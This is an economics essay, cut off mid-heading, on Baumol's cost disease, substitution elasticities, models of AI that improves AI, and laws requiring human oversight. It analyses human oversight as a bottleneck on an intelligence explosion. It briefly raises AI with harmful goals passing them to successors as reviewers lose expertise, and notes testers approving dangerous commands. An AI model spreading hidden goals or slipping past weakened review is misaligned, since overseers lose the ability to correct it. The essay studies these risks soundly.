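Baumol thought that how fast productivity grows depends largely on the nature of the activity. Someone buying an air conditioner doesn't care how many hours of labour went into it, so manufacturers can keep reducing those hours. But people judge teaching partly by class size. In 1967 he expected services that customers wouldn't give up, such as shops and universities, to employ a growing share of workers and slow economic growth.

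The American economy has shifted towards services, where productivity has grown more slowly than in goods production. *Structural Change within the Services Sector and the Future of Cost Disease* (Duernecker, Herrendorf and Valentinyi, 2022) reports that goods production (farming, mining, construction, manufacturing and utilities) fell from 45% of American output in 1947 to 20% in 2019. Output per unit of labour, adjusted for workers' skills, rose by about 2% a year in goods production but only 1.2% in services.

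Retail productivity, however, rose by 2.1% a year between 1947 and 2019, slightly faster than productivity in goods production. Baumol recognized that self-service and supermarkets had helped, but he wrongly thought that retailing couldn't keep improving as manufacturing did. His description is much more accurate for education, where productivity rose by 0.7% a year, and for hospitals and nursing homes, where it rose by 0.1%.

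Duernecker and colleagues divide 37 service industries into those whose productivity grew faster than the average for services and those where it grew more slowly. Fifteen switched groups between the first and second halves of the period, but they produced only about a fifth of all services. Most slow-improving work continued to improve slowly, though an industry's past productivity growth can't predict its future growth with certainty.

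### The size of the drag

In *Baumol's Diseases* (2008), the economist William Nordhaus tested Baumol's idea on data from American industries between 1948 and 2001. He found that slow-improving industries tended to take a growing share of spending, though the relationship was only marginally significant. He also compared how fast overall productivity would have grown with the early mix of industries and with the late one. The two rates differed by 0.27 to 0.89 percentage points a year, depending on the method.

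Duernecker and colleagues get smaller figures for 1949 to 2019. They calculate how fast productivity would have grown if each of 63 industries had kept its average share of output from the years around 1950:

| | Actual growth per year | Growth with the old mix of industries | Drag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total factor productivity | 0.57% | 0.81% | 0.24 points |
| Output per unit of labour | 1.51% | 1.67% | 0.16 points |

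Without the drag from slow-improving industries, total factor productivity would have been 18% higher by 2019. The drag was strongest in the 1980s, at 0.48 percentage points a year, and fell to 0.13 points in the 2010s. The drag on output per unit of labour is smaller, partly because many slow-improving industries produce a lot per worker, so moving people into them raises average output per worker.

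Some of the drag may be measurement error. Official figures show productivity in restaurants and bars falling by 0.5% a year. If better restaurants have replaced cheap ones, each meal takes more labour, but the statistics may not fully count the improvement in the food.

These calculations cover only the effect of the changing mix of industries. Slow-improving industries would have held growth back even if their shares had never changed. If every industry had improved by 2.35% a year, the average for the faster group of services, output per unit of labour would have grown about 0.8 percentage points a year faster. This is a rough upper limit on how much slow industries held growth back. The loss is large over 70 years, but growth without it would still have been far below 30% a year.

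### Whether the drag will continue

To forecast the drag, Duernecker and colleagues fit a model to how Americans have divided their spending. They estimate an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.27 between goods and services, so the two are poor substitutes. Between fast-improving and slow-improving services, σ is 1.03, so people switch fairly readily when one becomes expensive. Estimates from household spending surveys are also below 1 for the first pair and above 1 for the second.

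The share of income spent on slow-improving services rises partly because their prices rise, and partly because people choose to spend a larger share on them as they get richer. A rising share for health care therefore doesn't by itself prove that σ is low.

If every sector keeps improving at its 1999–2019 pace, the model predicts productivity growth will fall only slightly, from 0.81% a year over the next two decades to 0.74% in the 2070s and 2080s. Even if slow-improving services stop improving, the predicted decline is similar, from 0.73% to 0.65%. Most of the past drag on growth came from the shift out of goods production, which is nearly complete. Within services, the slow-improving group's share of output stays at about 60%.

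Şen (2020), in *Structural Change within the Services Sector, Baumol’s Cost Disease*, also expects slow-improving work to hold back growth less in developed countries. Duernecker is less optimistic about Europe, because services with stagnant productivity have expanded more there than in the United States.

These forecasts assume that no sector suddenly speeds up. Suppose AI raised productivity in the fast-improving services by 30% a year while everything else kept improving at its long-run pace. Productivity in services as a whole would rise by about 12% a year, and the economy would grow by about 10% at first. But goods production, once the fast-improving part of the economy, would now hold back growth. With σ at 0.27, the share of spending that goes to goods would rise from a fifth to a half in about 19 years, and growth would fall to 7% and continue falling towards 2%. This calculation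 treats σ within services as exactly 1 and ignores the effect of rising incomes. It suggests that a boom driven by faster office work could fade unless AI also sped up farming, manufacturing and construction.

### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2015) asked what economic data should look like if information technology were about to make growth explode. In his model, firms combine labour with "information capital", such as computers and software, which improves rapidly. Growth rises without bound if the elasticity of substitution between the two (σ) is above 1, but not if it is below 1. He counts growth above 20% a year as a singularity, a much weaker standard than infinite output.

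He derived seven tests and applied them to American data, mostly up to 2012 or 2014:

| What should happen before a singularity | What the data showed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers spend a growing share on whatever gets cheaper fastest | The share fell slightly | Negative |
| Productivity growth speeds up | It averaged 1.3% a year, with no acceleration | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rises towards 100% | It rose by about 0.5 points a year after 2000 | Positive |
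| Capital gets cheaper ever faster, relative to wages | The annual fall slowed from 1.5% in the 1990s to 0.5% | Negative |
| Capital grows much faster than output | It grew slightly more slowly | Negative |
| Information capital becomes most of all capital | Software rose from 0.7% to 1.6% between 1990 and 2012 | Positive |
| Wages grow ever faster | Growth slowed from 2.0% a year in the 1990s to 1.1% | Negative |

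In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20% a year at about the time capital's share of income reaches 80%. If the share kept rising at its pace since 2000, it would reach 80% around 2100, give or take 20 years. The test based on information capital gave a date more than a century away.

Even the positive results were weak. Nordhaus warns that housing or measurement errors may explain much of the rise in capital's share. He also calls his projection of that share primitive. It assumes the trend continues in a straight line, but the share could rise faster if AI suddenly became able to do far more work. In a forum discussion of the paper, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, one commenter objected that the tests rely on a small amount of fairly short-term data.

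The tests are better at ruling out a smooth acceleration that is already well under way. In the earlier example of an economy whose growth rate is always 2% times its output, growth reaches 5% a year two decades before output becomes infinite and 10% one decade before, which would be clear in the statistics. But the tests could give little warning if growth stayed normal until AI took over research and then rose within a few years.

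Newer data haven't changed this conclusion. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows six indicators from Nordhaus's 2021 paper. Its July 2026 update finds "no decisive evidence of transformation at present".

American productivity growth may have picked up in 2025, but early estimates differ. Fortune (2026) reports that Erik Brynjolfsson puts it at about 2.7%, nearly double the average of the past decade, though he says it will take several more periods of strong growth to confirm a trend. *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, an article from *The Economist* in The Nightly, gives an estimate of only 1.9%, just below the long-run average.

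The cause is also disputed. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* compares the recent rise in productivity with the one after the 2009 financial crisis, when firms cut labour faster than output fell. In the boom of the late 1990s, by contrast, output growth rose from about 3% a year to 5%. Even if Brynjolfsson's higher figure is right, one year at 2.7% is within the range of past booms, so it can't show that a singularity has begun.

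### Computers became cheap and their share of income fell

Computing is the most extreme example of an input that became plentiful. Conversable Economist quotes Jones's estimate that a desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s, yet American income per person kept growing by about 2% a year. According to Jones and Tonetti, productivity in computer manufacturing rose by 12.8% a year between 1987 and 2017, but growth in the whole economy stayed far below that rate.

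Jones and Tonetti also track the share of private business income that goes to computers. It rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0% over the next 25 years, even as computers became widespread. That fall is what we would expect if σ is below 1, because firms then buy more computing as it gets cheaper, but not enough to maintain its share of their spending.

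The fall is much smaller than Jones and Tonetti's preferred σ of 0.3 would imply by itself. In Nordhaus's two-product model, spending on the product that is getting cheaper, relative to spending on the other, changes each year by

(σ − 1) × the annual fall in its relative price.

Suppose computing became 10% cheaper each year relative to everything else, which is about the rate Nordhaus gives for information equipment in the decade before he wrote. If σ were 0.3, computers' share would have fallen from 4.3% to 0.8% in 25 years. A fall to 3.0% fits a σ of about 0.85.

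Jones and Tonetti's model can account for the difference, because computers were also taking over new tasks, which would have kept their share higher. But this means the share alone isn't enough to determine σ. It could fall by the same amount if tasks are very poor substitutes and computers took on many new ones, or if tasks are fairly good substitutes and computers took on few.

Other explanations don't involve σ. The 4.3% peak came during an investment boom, so part of the later fall may have been a return to normal. Firms may also have shifted spending from hardware to software. In Nordhaus's data, computers fell from 0.7% to 0.5% of all private capital between 1990 and 2012, while software's share more than doubled.

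Consumers, unlike firms, devoted a growing share of their spending to computers as prices fell. Nordhaus notes that this share rose from about 2.0% to 2.6% in the decade after 2000. That fits a σ of 1.25, perhaps because people kept finding new uses for computers. The rise in the business share in the late 1990s also doesn't fit a constant σ below 1, unless computers were taking over new tasks quickly. The history of computers is good evidence that an enormous improvement in one input need not transform growth, but it doesn't strongly support any particular value of σ.

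### Estimates of substitution

Economists have most often estimated σ between capital and labour. Jones and Tonetti cite an analysis by Gechert and others that combines many earlier studies, as well as recent work by Young and by Oberfield and Raval, all of which find values below 1.

| What people or firms substitute | Estimate of σ | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Capital for labour | 0.3 | Gechert and others |
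| Capital for labour | 0.4–0.5 | Young |
| Capital for labour | 0.5–0.7 | Oberfield and Raval |
| Goods for services | 0.27 | Duernecker and colleagues |
| Fast-improving for slow-improving services | 1.03 | Duernecker and colleagues |
| One kind of consumer spending for others | About 0.8 | Implied by Nordhaus's data for 1929–2012 |

The consumer figure is unstable. The same data give a value of about 0.6 when the whole period is estimated at once and nearly 1.2 for the years since 1990, though the recent figure is too uncertain to show that σ has risen above 1.

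The weak-link argument needs an estimate of σ between tasks, and none of these is one. Jones and Tonetti treat the estimates for capital and labour as an upper limit on it. When wages rise, a warehouse can rely more on the work its machines already do, or it can buy robots to take over the packing. Studies of capital and labour count both responses, but only the first is substitution between tasks. The value for tasks should therefore be lower, which is why Jones and Tonetti chose 0.3. Buying robots is automation, so a low σ between tasks doesn't mean firms will be slow to replace people.

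The estimates have even less to do with human oversight. "Labour" includes surgeons, cooks and lorry drivers, and "capital" includes office buildings, so a firm's ability to replace an average worker with average equipment doesn't show whether it can replace a reviewer with an automated test. The figures for goods and services describe what consumers want to buy, not how firms check their work.

Estimating σ for oversight requires knowing how firms change their mix of AI work and human review when the relative cost of the two changes. At the software company whose code output tripled, output rose about 1.8-fold relative to careful review, but the company's figures don't include the costs. σ would be about 0.26 if AI had made writing code ten times cheaper relative to reviewing it, and about 0.87 if it had only halved the relative cost. The company's target for code output may also have changed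 the mix.

### What partial automation can show about full automation

People were still essential somewhere in the economy in every year of these data, so they are good evidence about partial automation but not about full automation. They support the claim that rapid progress in some tasks can leave overall growth almost unchanged. Computers didn't transform growth, so anyone who expects AI to do so by improving office software alone has to explain why its effect would be different.

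Unlike earlier machines, AI is also making progress in some services where productivity has grown slowly. Duernecker and colleagues' list of slow-improving services includes computer systems design, where productivity rose by only 0.8% a year, and legal services, at 0.4%. These are now among the jobs AI agents can help with most. Productivity in taxis and other passenger ground transport fell by 0.7% a year, the second-worst record of all 37 industries, and companies now run taxis without drivers. If AI speeds up productivity growth in slow-improving work, the Baumol effect weakens. These examples don't show that hospitals and schools, which employ far more people than taxi firms, will improve as quickly.

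How long weak links delay an explosion depends on how fast machines take over the remaining tasks, as well as on σ. In the earlier example, AI took over 1% of today's human tasks every year and became infinitely productive at them. If that continues until no human tasks are left, growth reaches 30% a year at the points below, which also cover automation at five times the pace:

| σ | Machines take over 1% of today's human tasks a year | Machines take over 5% a year |
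|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | After 95 years, with 5% of the tasks left | After 15 years, with 27% left |
| 0.5 | After 92 years, with 8% left | After 12 years, with 38% left |
| 0.7 | After 87 years, with 13% left | After 7 years, with 64% left |
| 0.9 | After 62 years, with 38% left | At once |

At the slower pace of automation, raising σ from 0.3 to 0.7 brings explosive growth forward by only eight years, while automating five times as fast brings it forward by about 80 years. So if machines will eventually do everything, better evidence on the pace of automation would improve forecasts of when explosive growth begins more than better estimates of σ would.

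The value of σ matters much more if people keep some tasks permanently. If they kept 10% of today's human tasks, such as approving AI's decisions, growth at the slower pace would never reach 30% a year with σ at 0.3 or 0.5. It would peak at about 15% or 21%, respectively, just before automation stopped, then fall to the rate at which people could improve at the tasks they had kept. With σ at 0.7, growth would pass 30% about three years before automation stopped.

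## Whether human researchers limit AI that improves AI

How soon machines take over people's remaining tasks depends partly on how fast AI improves. AI companies could speed up that improvement by automating AI research, even while hospitals, builders and banks still relied on people. A fast takeoff, in which AI moves within months or a few years from helping with work to driving very rapid technical change, may therefore require removing the human bottleneck only in AI research. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI already writes most of the code at the companies that build it, but doesn't yet make their research productive enough for progress to keep accelerating by itself.

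### When the loop sustains itself

If researchers find a better way to train AI, their company can build a more capable model with the same computing power. That model can then help them find the next improvement. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines when this loop would keep speeding up even if the company added no people or chips, which the paper calls a self-sustaining acceleration.

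Let A be algorithmic efficiency, which is higher when it takes less computing power to train a model of a given ability. Let C be the capability of the company's best models. A higher A affects the discovery of further improvements directly, often by leaving only harder ones to find. It also raises C, and more capable models do more of the research. An elasticity measures the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%, and acceleration sustains itself if

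(elasticity of new improvements to A) + (elasticity of new improvements to C × elasticity of C to A) > 1.

Suppose that a 1% rise in A raises the yearly amount of improvement by 0.4% directly and by another 0.5% through better models. The total is 0.9%, so A's growth rate falls by about 7% each time A doubles. If the effect through better models were 0.7%, the total would be 1.1%, and the growth rate would rise by about 7% with each doubling.

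A company can pass the test while people still do some of the research. Even full automation doesn't guarantee a pass, because the difficulty of finding improvements could grow faster than AI's ability to find them. The mathematician I. J. Good overlooked this in 1965 when he wrote that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion.

### How far away the threshold is

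To apply the test, Cunningham and colleagues rewrite it as a product of three numbers that has to exceed 1:

return to research × research gained per point of capability × points of capability gained from better algorithms.

They set the first number at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and the resources that companies put into research both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Multiplying algorithmic efficiency by about 2.7 adds roughly 6.5 points, so the third number is 6.5. The second number must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that one more point of capability has to make research at least 15% more productive. One point is the difference between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

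Each point appears to have recently raised productivity by about 9%. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. In 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, whereas 15% per point would have made them about nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's estimate is very likely too high. If their productivity only doubled, each point added about 4%.

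The staff also think the gain per point is rising, which an average over 16 points can hide. If productivity rose by only 30% over the first eight points and reached a fourfold gain by the sixteenth, each of the last eight points added 15%. So if the staff were right, Anthropic could already be at the threshold.

The threshold is uncertain too. Published estimates of how fast algorithms improve range from 1.5 to 10 times a year. With everything else unchanged, the required gain would be:

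| Yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency | Research gain needed per point of capability |
|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 18% |
| 3 times | 15% |
| 10 times | 7% |

At the fastest rate, a 9% gain would already be enough. But companies may now be increasing their research resources much faster than threefold a year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research resources are growing faster but algorithms are improving at the same pace, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher. The comparison of 9% with 15% is therefore a reasonable best guess, but it's still possible that the loop already sustains itself.

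### Getting better at AI research and little else

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which help produce other goods and services. The feedback loop needs only the narrow ones. AI could become superhuman at speeding up training code without getting much better at running a hospital.

Broad capabilities will accelerate too only if better algorithms keep improving them. In the example where the elasticities add up to 1.1, suppose each 1% rise in A also makes further algorithmic progress 0.2% less effective at improving broad capabilities. The total for broad capabilities is then 1.1 − 0.2 = 0.9, which is below 1, so their growth wouldn't accelerate even though algorithms would keep improving ever faster.

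Cunningham and colleagues expect acceleration to come first in narrow areas where a computer can quickly check the result, such as programming and mathematics. They think the effect of algorithmic progress on capability has so far been roughly constant. But their evidence comes from benchmarks, which may measure narrow capabilities better than broad ones.

Even narrow acceleration may be temporary. If half of the computing power in training goes into a step that AI can improve and half into one that it can't, reducing the first step's computing power to zero only halves the total. Progress then stalls until AI can improve the other step.

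### More tasks for AI and more AI workers

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) looks more closely at what human researchers still do. In its model, better AI technology helps research in two ways: greater capability lets AI do a larger share of research tasks, and greater efficiency lets the same chips do more work on those tasks, as if there were more AI workers.

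Improvements in AI's efficiency and improvements in its capability can't replace each other. If only efficiency improves, a laboratory gets more and more AI programmers, but their work is still held up by the tasks that only people can do. Improving capability alone lets AI do more kinds of work, but a fixed number of AI workers has to cover them all.

The model has five parameters:

- η (eta) is the percentage by which AI work per chip rises when AI technology improves by 1%.
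- μ (mu) is the percentage by which the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks when AI technology improves by 1%.
- λ (lambda) is the percentage by which progress speeds up when research effort rises by 1%. It is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work.
- β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find.
- σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks, which Tadepalli assumes is below 1.

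With a fixed number of people and chips, AI progress explodes only if both of these conditions hold:

λη > β

λμ > (1 − σ)β

The first condition requires the AI workforce to grow fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The second requires human-only tasks to shrink fast enough that they don't hold back everything else. They have to shrink faster when tasks are poorer substitutes for each other. If σ is 0.61, Tadepalli's main estimate, λμ has to exceed 0.39β, but if σ is 0.2, the threshold rises to 0.8β.

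In this model, the share of research tasks that only humans do keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, and progress can still explode. Human researchers therefore prevent an explosion only if AI takes over their tasks too slowly or if they permanently keep some fixed share of the work.

Tadepalli expresses each condition as a "return" that must exceed 1. For efficiency, he estimates that the work AI does per unit of computing grows about 2.5-fold each year, while research staff grows about 2.4-fold. This gives a return of 1.07, barely above the threshold.

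His estimate for capability is 3.45. He starts from METR's time horizons, which have doubled every 131 days since 2023, and attributes 46% of that growth to better software rather than more training computation. He then uses the lengths of METR's 96 test tasks to estimate that each doubling lets AI do 60% of the work that only people could do before. It is a big assumption that these tasks represent a laboratory's work, which may include many more long and messy projects.

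To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the inputs:

| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold and AI progress explodes | 49% |
| Only the capability condition holds | 37% |
| Only the efficiency condition holds | 7% |
| Neither condition holds | 7% |

He warns that 49% isn't the probability of an explosion. The simulations cover the range of published estimates, which are noisy and come from different periods. The most important uncertainty is how fast AI becomes more efficient. The estimates he combines range from an improvement of about 1.1 times a year, which would imply a return of 0.1, to 3.2 times a year, which would imply 1.4.

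The model leaves out the chips that researchers need to test their ideas, and it doesn't cover full automation. If AI chose research directions better than any person could, the model would count that only as a gain in efficiency. Chan and colleagues estimate that, after full automation, the pace of AI progress could increase tenfold within about 18 months, but only if returns to research stayed at recent levels and no other bottleneck appeared.

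### Whether better judgment can save computing power

Researchers test ideas in AI by training models. If every idea needs a large test, a million AI systems doing research may spend most of their time waiting for chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how easily research labour can replace computing power, using 2014–2024 data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek.

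Treating all computing power alike gives a σ of 2.58, so labour and computing are good substitutes. Counting only experiments close to the size of the company's largest models gives the opposite result, with a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

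The same spending can support both answers. Suppose that wages stay the same, the price of a calculation falls to a tenth, and the largest models need 100 times as many calculations to train. A company now spends a larger share of its research budget on computing. Because calculations are cheaper, the company appears to have switched from labour to computing, as it would if σ were above 1. But a full-scale experiment costs ten times as much as before. If researchers need such experiments, the company is spending more on them because it can't do without them, which implies that σ is below 1.

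The data are too limited to show which result is right. Whitfill and Wu have only 27 yearly observations and no data on how much computing each company used for research. They assume it was always one third of the amount used for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. Assuming the wrong ratio doesn't affect the results if the true ratio stayed constant. But if it changed much over the decade, both results could be wrong, especially the one based on large experiments.

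If σ is above 1, more AI researchers could make up for a lack of chips, and software alone might produce an explosion. If σ is below 1, a fixed stock of chips limits research effort however many AI researchers there are. Whitfill and Wu find an explosion implausible in that case, because it would require ideas to become easier to find as AI advanced.

Choosing better experiments can save computing power. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well people and AI models do this on eight open-ended AI research problems. A person or an AI model proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI programmer carried them out for everyone. Each attempt could use one advanced chip for up to 40 hours. At least two of the 24 human experts tried each problem, and the study compared the models with the best human attempt.

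The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best experts and cost about one thirtieth as much as the average expert. The margin of error on the efficiency figure is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37 times. The efficiency of leading models had doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

The models' final scores, however, grew at a steady rate, doubling relative to the experts' scores every 14.6 months. One likely reason for the difference is that progress on a problem slows as an attempt goes on. If the experts spent half their computing time on a last small improvement, a slightly better model could match their result in half the time.

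*TasteVal* is good evidence that AI can replace some human judgment and save computing power in small experiments with quick feedback. It doesn't show whether small experiments can replace large ones. It also gives researchers a problem to solve, so it doesn't test whether AI can pick the right problem. In Anthropic's test of choosing between research proposals, the best model agreed with experienced researchers less often than those researchers agreed with each other.

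### What laboratories report

In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant speed-up in Google DeepMind's AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. DeepMind's internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute to the work. Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

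In November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described AI that helps improve AI as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). DeepMind had released four Gemini 4 models in five weeks. This release schedule is weak evidence of acceleration, because a quick series of models with different speeds and prices doesn't show that the best model is improving faster than before.

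Both statements can be true. If improvements are getting harder to find, progress would have slowed without AI's help, and a steady rate could mean that AI is offsetting the slowdown. AI's contribution would then be large, but the feedback loop would not yet be strong enough to sustain an acceleration. AI may also have begun to help much more during the autumn, but one interview can't establish that.

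Anthropic reports larger changes. Its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025, according to *When AI builds itself*. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, since a thousand may contribute less than one good idea. Chan and colleagues cite a more informative measure, the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI does by itself, with people supervising it only in broad terms. That share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August.

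Tadepalli's model implies that if AI did 26% of research tasks and people did the rest without help, even unlimited AI workers could raise research effort to at most 2.2 times what people could achieve alone. The 74% of tasks left to people would prevent further gains. The true limit is higher, because AI also helps people with those tasks.

Anthropic's figures also allow a rough check of Tadepalli's estimate for capability. The share of work that AI didn't do by itself fell from 99% to 74% in five months. Using that rate of decline in his formula, with his other inputs unchanged, gives a return of about 0.96 instead of 3.45, which is slightly too low for an explosion. The check relies on only five months of data from one company, and AI may be able to do more than Anthropic lets it do alone. Even so, the result makes Tadepalli's claim that efficiency is the likelier obstacle much less certain.

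Outsiders can't easily tell whether human researchers limit AI that improves AI. METR saw confidential evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but before publication Anthropic removed most of what METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other AI developers. METR adds that much of the evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations.

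### People kept for their ability or for control

Google's 88% figure doesn't separate changes that needed a person's skill from changes that a person steered to keep control. If people are involved because AI would do worse without them, their role should shrink as AI improves, whereas people who are there to keep control would stay involved even if AI outperformed them.

Human researchers stay involved partly because they can still do some work that AI can't. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. Another reason is to keep control. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, reports that Google never intends to drop human oversight of the process completely. A laboratory could separate the two reasons by letting agents run a random sample of projects alone and comparing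 the results with those of mixed teams of people and agents. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies for similar data on how well agents, people and mixed teams do.

Keeping people for control could prevent a self-sustaining acceleration, but research could still speed up greatly first. Suppose that people permanently keep a fixed share of research tasks, all researchers move to those tasks, and AI does unlimited amounts of everything else. In Tadepalli's model, research effort can then rise by at most:

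| Share of research tasks that people keep | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 72 times | 2,200 times |
| 10% | 27 times | 370 times |
| 25% | 7 times | 35 times |

Progress would speed up by less than this, because researchers duplicate each other's work and need chips for experiments. If λ were 0.5, for example, 27 times as much effort would make progress about five times faster.

How much human oversight slows a project also depends on how often people step in. Suppose an agent runs 20 two-hour experiments, one after another, and each approval takes eight hours. The project takes 40 hours with no approvals, 48 if a person approves only the final result, and 200 if a person has to approve every experiment.

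People could instead review each new generation of AI before it helps to build the next. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) shows that AI capability can't become infinite in a finite time unless the time per generation shrinks rapidly towards zero. If the first generation takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the last, infinitely many generations fit into two years. With a one-month review after each generation, the first 20 take about 44 months, and infinitely many can never be completed because each takes at least a month.

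This fixed review rules out a singularity, but progress could still be extremely fast. Later generations would arrive about once a month. If each were twice as capable as the last, capability would rise roughly 4,000-fold a year. Training runs can now take three months or more, so they could also set a minimum time per generation. However, companies can improve an existing model without training a new one from scratch.

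A review gives people control only if they understand what they are approving. Chan and colleagues warn that as people do less AI research, they may lose the opportunity and expertise to find problems. AI with harmful goals could then pass those goals on to its successors. Researchers whom a company keeps to oversee AI therefore still need some of the skills that they no longer need to do the research itself.

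### Faster AI research in a supervised economy

AI research could accelerate while the rest of the economy still required people to approve AI's work. Better AI would then reach hospitals and banks sooner, but their staff would still have to check its work. In the earlier example where review has a weight of 10% and σ is 0.5, output can't exceed ten times its starting level, however fast AI research goes. Output reaches nine times its starting level once everything except review has improved 81-fold. That takes just over six years if everything else doubles every year, or 19 months if it doubles every three months.

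This example greatly exaggerates how quickly the economy could change, because firms also have to buy equipment and reorganise their work. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

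Faster research could raise the limit if it made checking faster. If new tools let each person check twice as much work to the same standard, the limit in the example would rise from 10 to 20 times the starting output. Automated researchers might make such tools quickly for software, where tests give immediate feedback. They would probably find it harder to speed up checks on a medical treatment or a five-year business plan.

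Some scientific work would also remain slow even if no one had to approve it. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers used AI widely but got less help from it in the laboratory. Better AI might suggest a thousand new materials in a day, but people or machines would still have to make and test them.

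Jones's warning that AI's dangers may arrive before its benefits applies here too. For instance, a company or government with far better AI than its rivals could gain a large advantage in cyberattacks, even if most businesses still checked everything their AI did. Economic growth could therefore stay close to normal during a takeoff that greatly changed who held power.

Supervised deployment might eventually slow AI research. AI companies need ever more chips, and Cunningham and colleagues point out that even minor obstacles to deployment would reduce the revenue to pay for them. But these companies still get much of their money from investors rather than customers, so slow deployment would have less effect on research as long as investors expected large profits later.

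## Whether law, liability and company rules will keep people in the loop

A firm may keep people checking its AI even after the checks cost more than they save, because a law requires it or one bad mistake could ruin the firm. The EU's AI Act is the best-known such law, but its main rule on human oversight doesn't require people to approve what AI does, and no firm has to comply with that rule until December 2027.

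### What the EU requires, and from when

Article 14 of the Act covers "high-risk" AI, which includes systems used in hiring, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and AI in products such as medical devices and machinery. The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires the maker of such a system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, spot unexpected behaviour, override its output and stop it safely. The maker must also help them stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations.

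The article requires people to confirm individual results only when a remote biometric identification system identifies someone. Nobody may act on the match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. This rule doesn't apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

A duty to make oversight possible takes far less time to meet than a duty to approve each decision. Suppose an employer uses AI to sort 10,000 job applications, and a person needs three minutes to check one. Approving every decision would take 500 hours, and having two people confirm each one would take 1,000. Article 14 requires oversight but allows AI to act autonomously, so a trained person could instead monitor the system, investigate odd results and step in when necessary. That might take 20 hours, and it need not take ten times as long for 100,000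 applications.

The rule was due to apply to uses such as hiring from 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products from a year later. An amendment in July moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains. One reason was a lack of technical standards. Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard only in October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act – Implementation timeline*. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment only bought time.

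The first delay lasts 16 months. If the length of tasks AI agents can finish keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow about 20-fold over that period. The Act's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* also exempts most high-risk systems already on the market, unless their design changes significantly after the rules begin to apply.

Most coding agents fall outside the Act's high-risk list. The Act also largely exempts research on unreleased AI, where a fast takeoff would probably begin. Chan and colleagues find that current reporting rules either don't adequately cover AI companies' internal use of AI for research or don't specify what they should report.

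### Decisions that the law reserves for people

The EU's data protection law comes closer to requiring approval. It gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. It makes exceptions when the person explicitly consents, a contract requires such a decision or another law allows it. Under the first two exceptions, people can still ask for a human to intervene. If the employer in the example could use one of those two, and 5% of the 9,900 rejected applicants asked for a human review, the checks would take about 25 hours instead of 500.

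Under California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since 2025, a health insurer can't let AI refuse care as medically unnecessary, and only a doctor or another qualified health professional can do so. If AI would approve 850 of every 1,000 requests, professionals have to examine the other 150. The law slows down refusals, but it doesn't limit how quickly patients can receive care that the AI would approve.

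Both rules show how lawmakers can protect people from harmful decisions without requiring a person to review every helpful one. But neither rule guarantees careful review. In Anthropic's trial, testers approved most of the dangerous commands even though they could have blocked them.

### Who pays when an autonomous system makes a mistake

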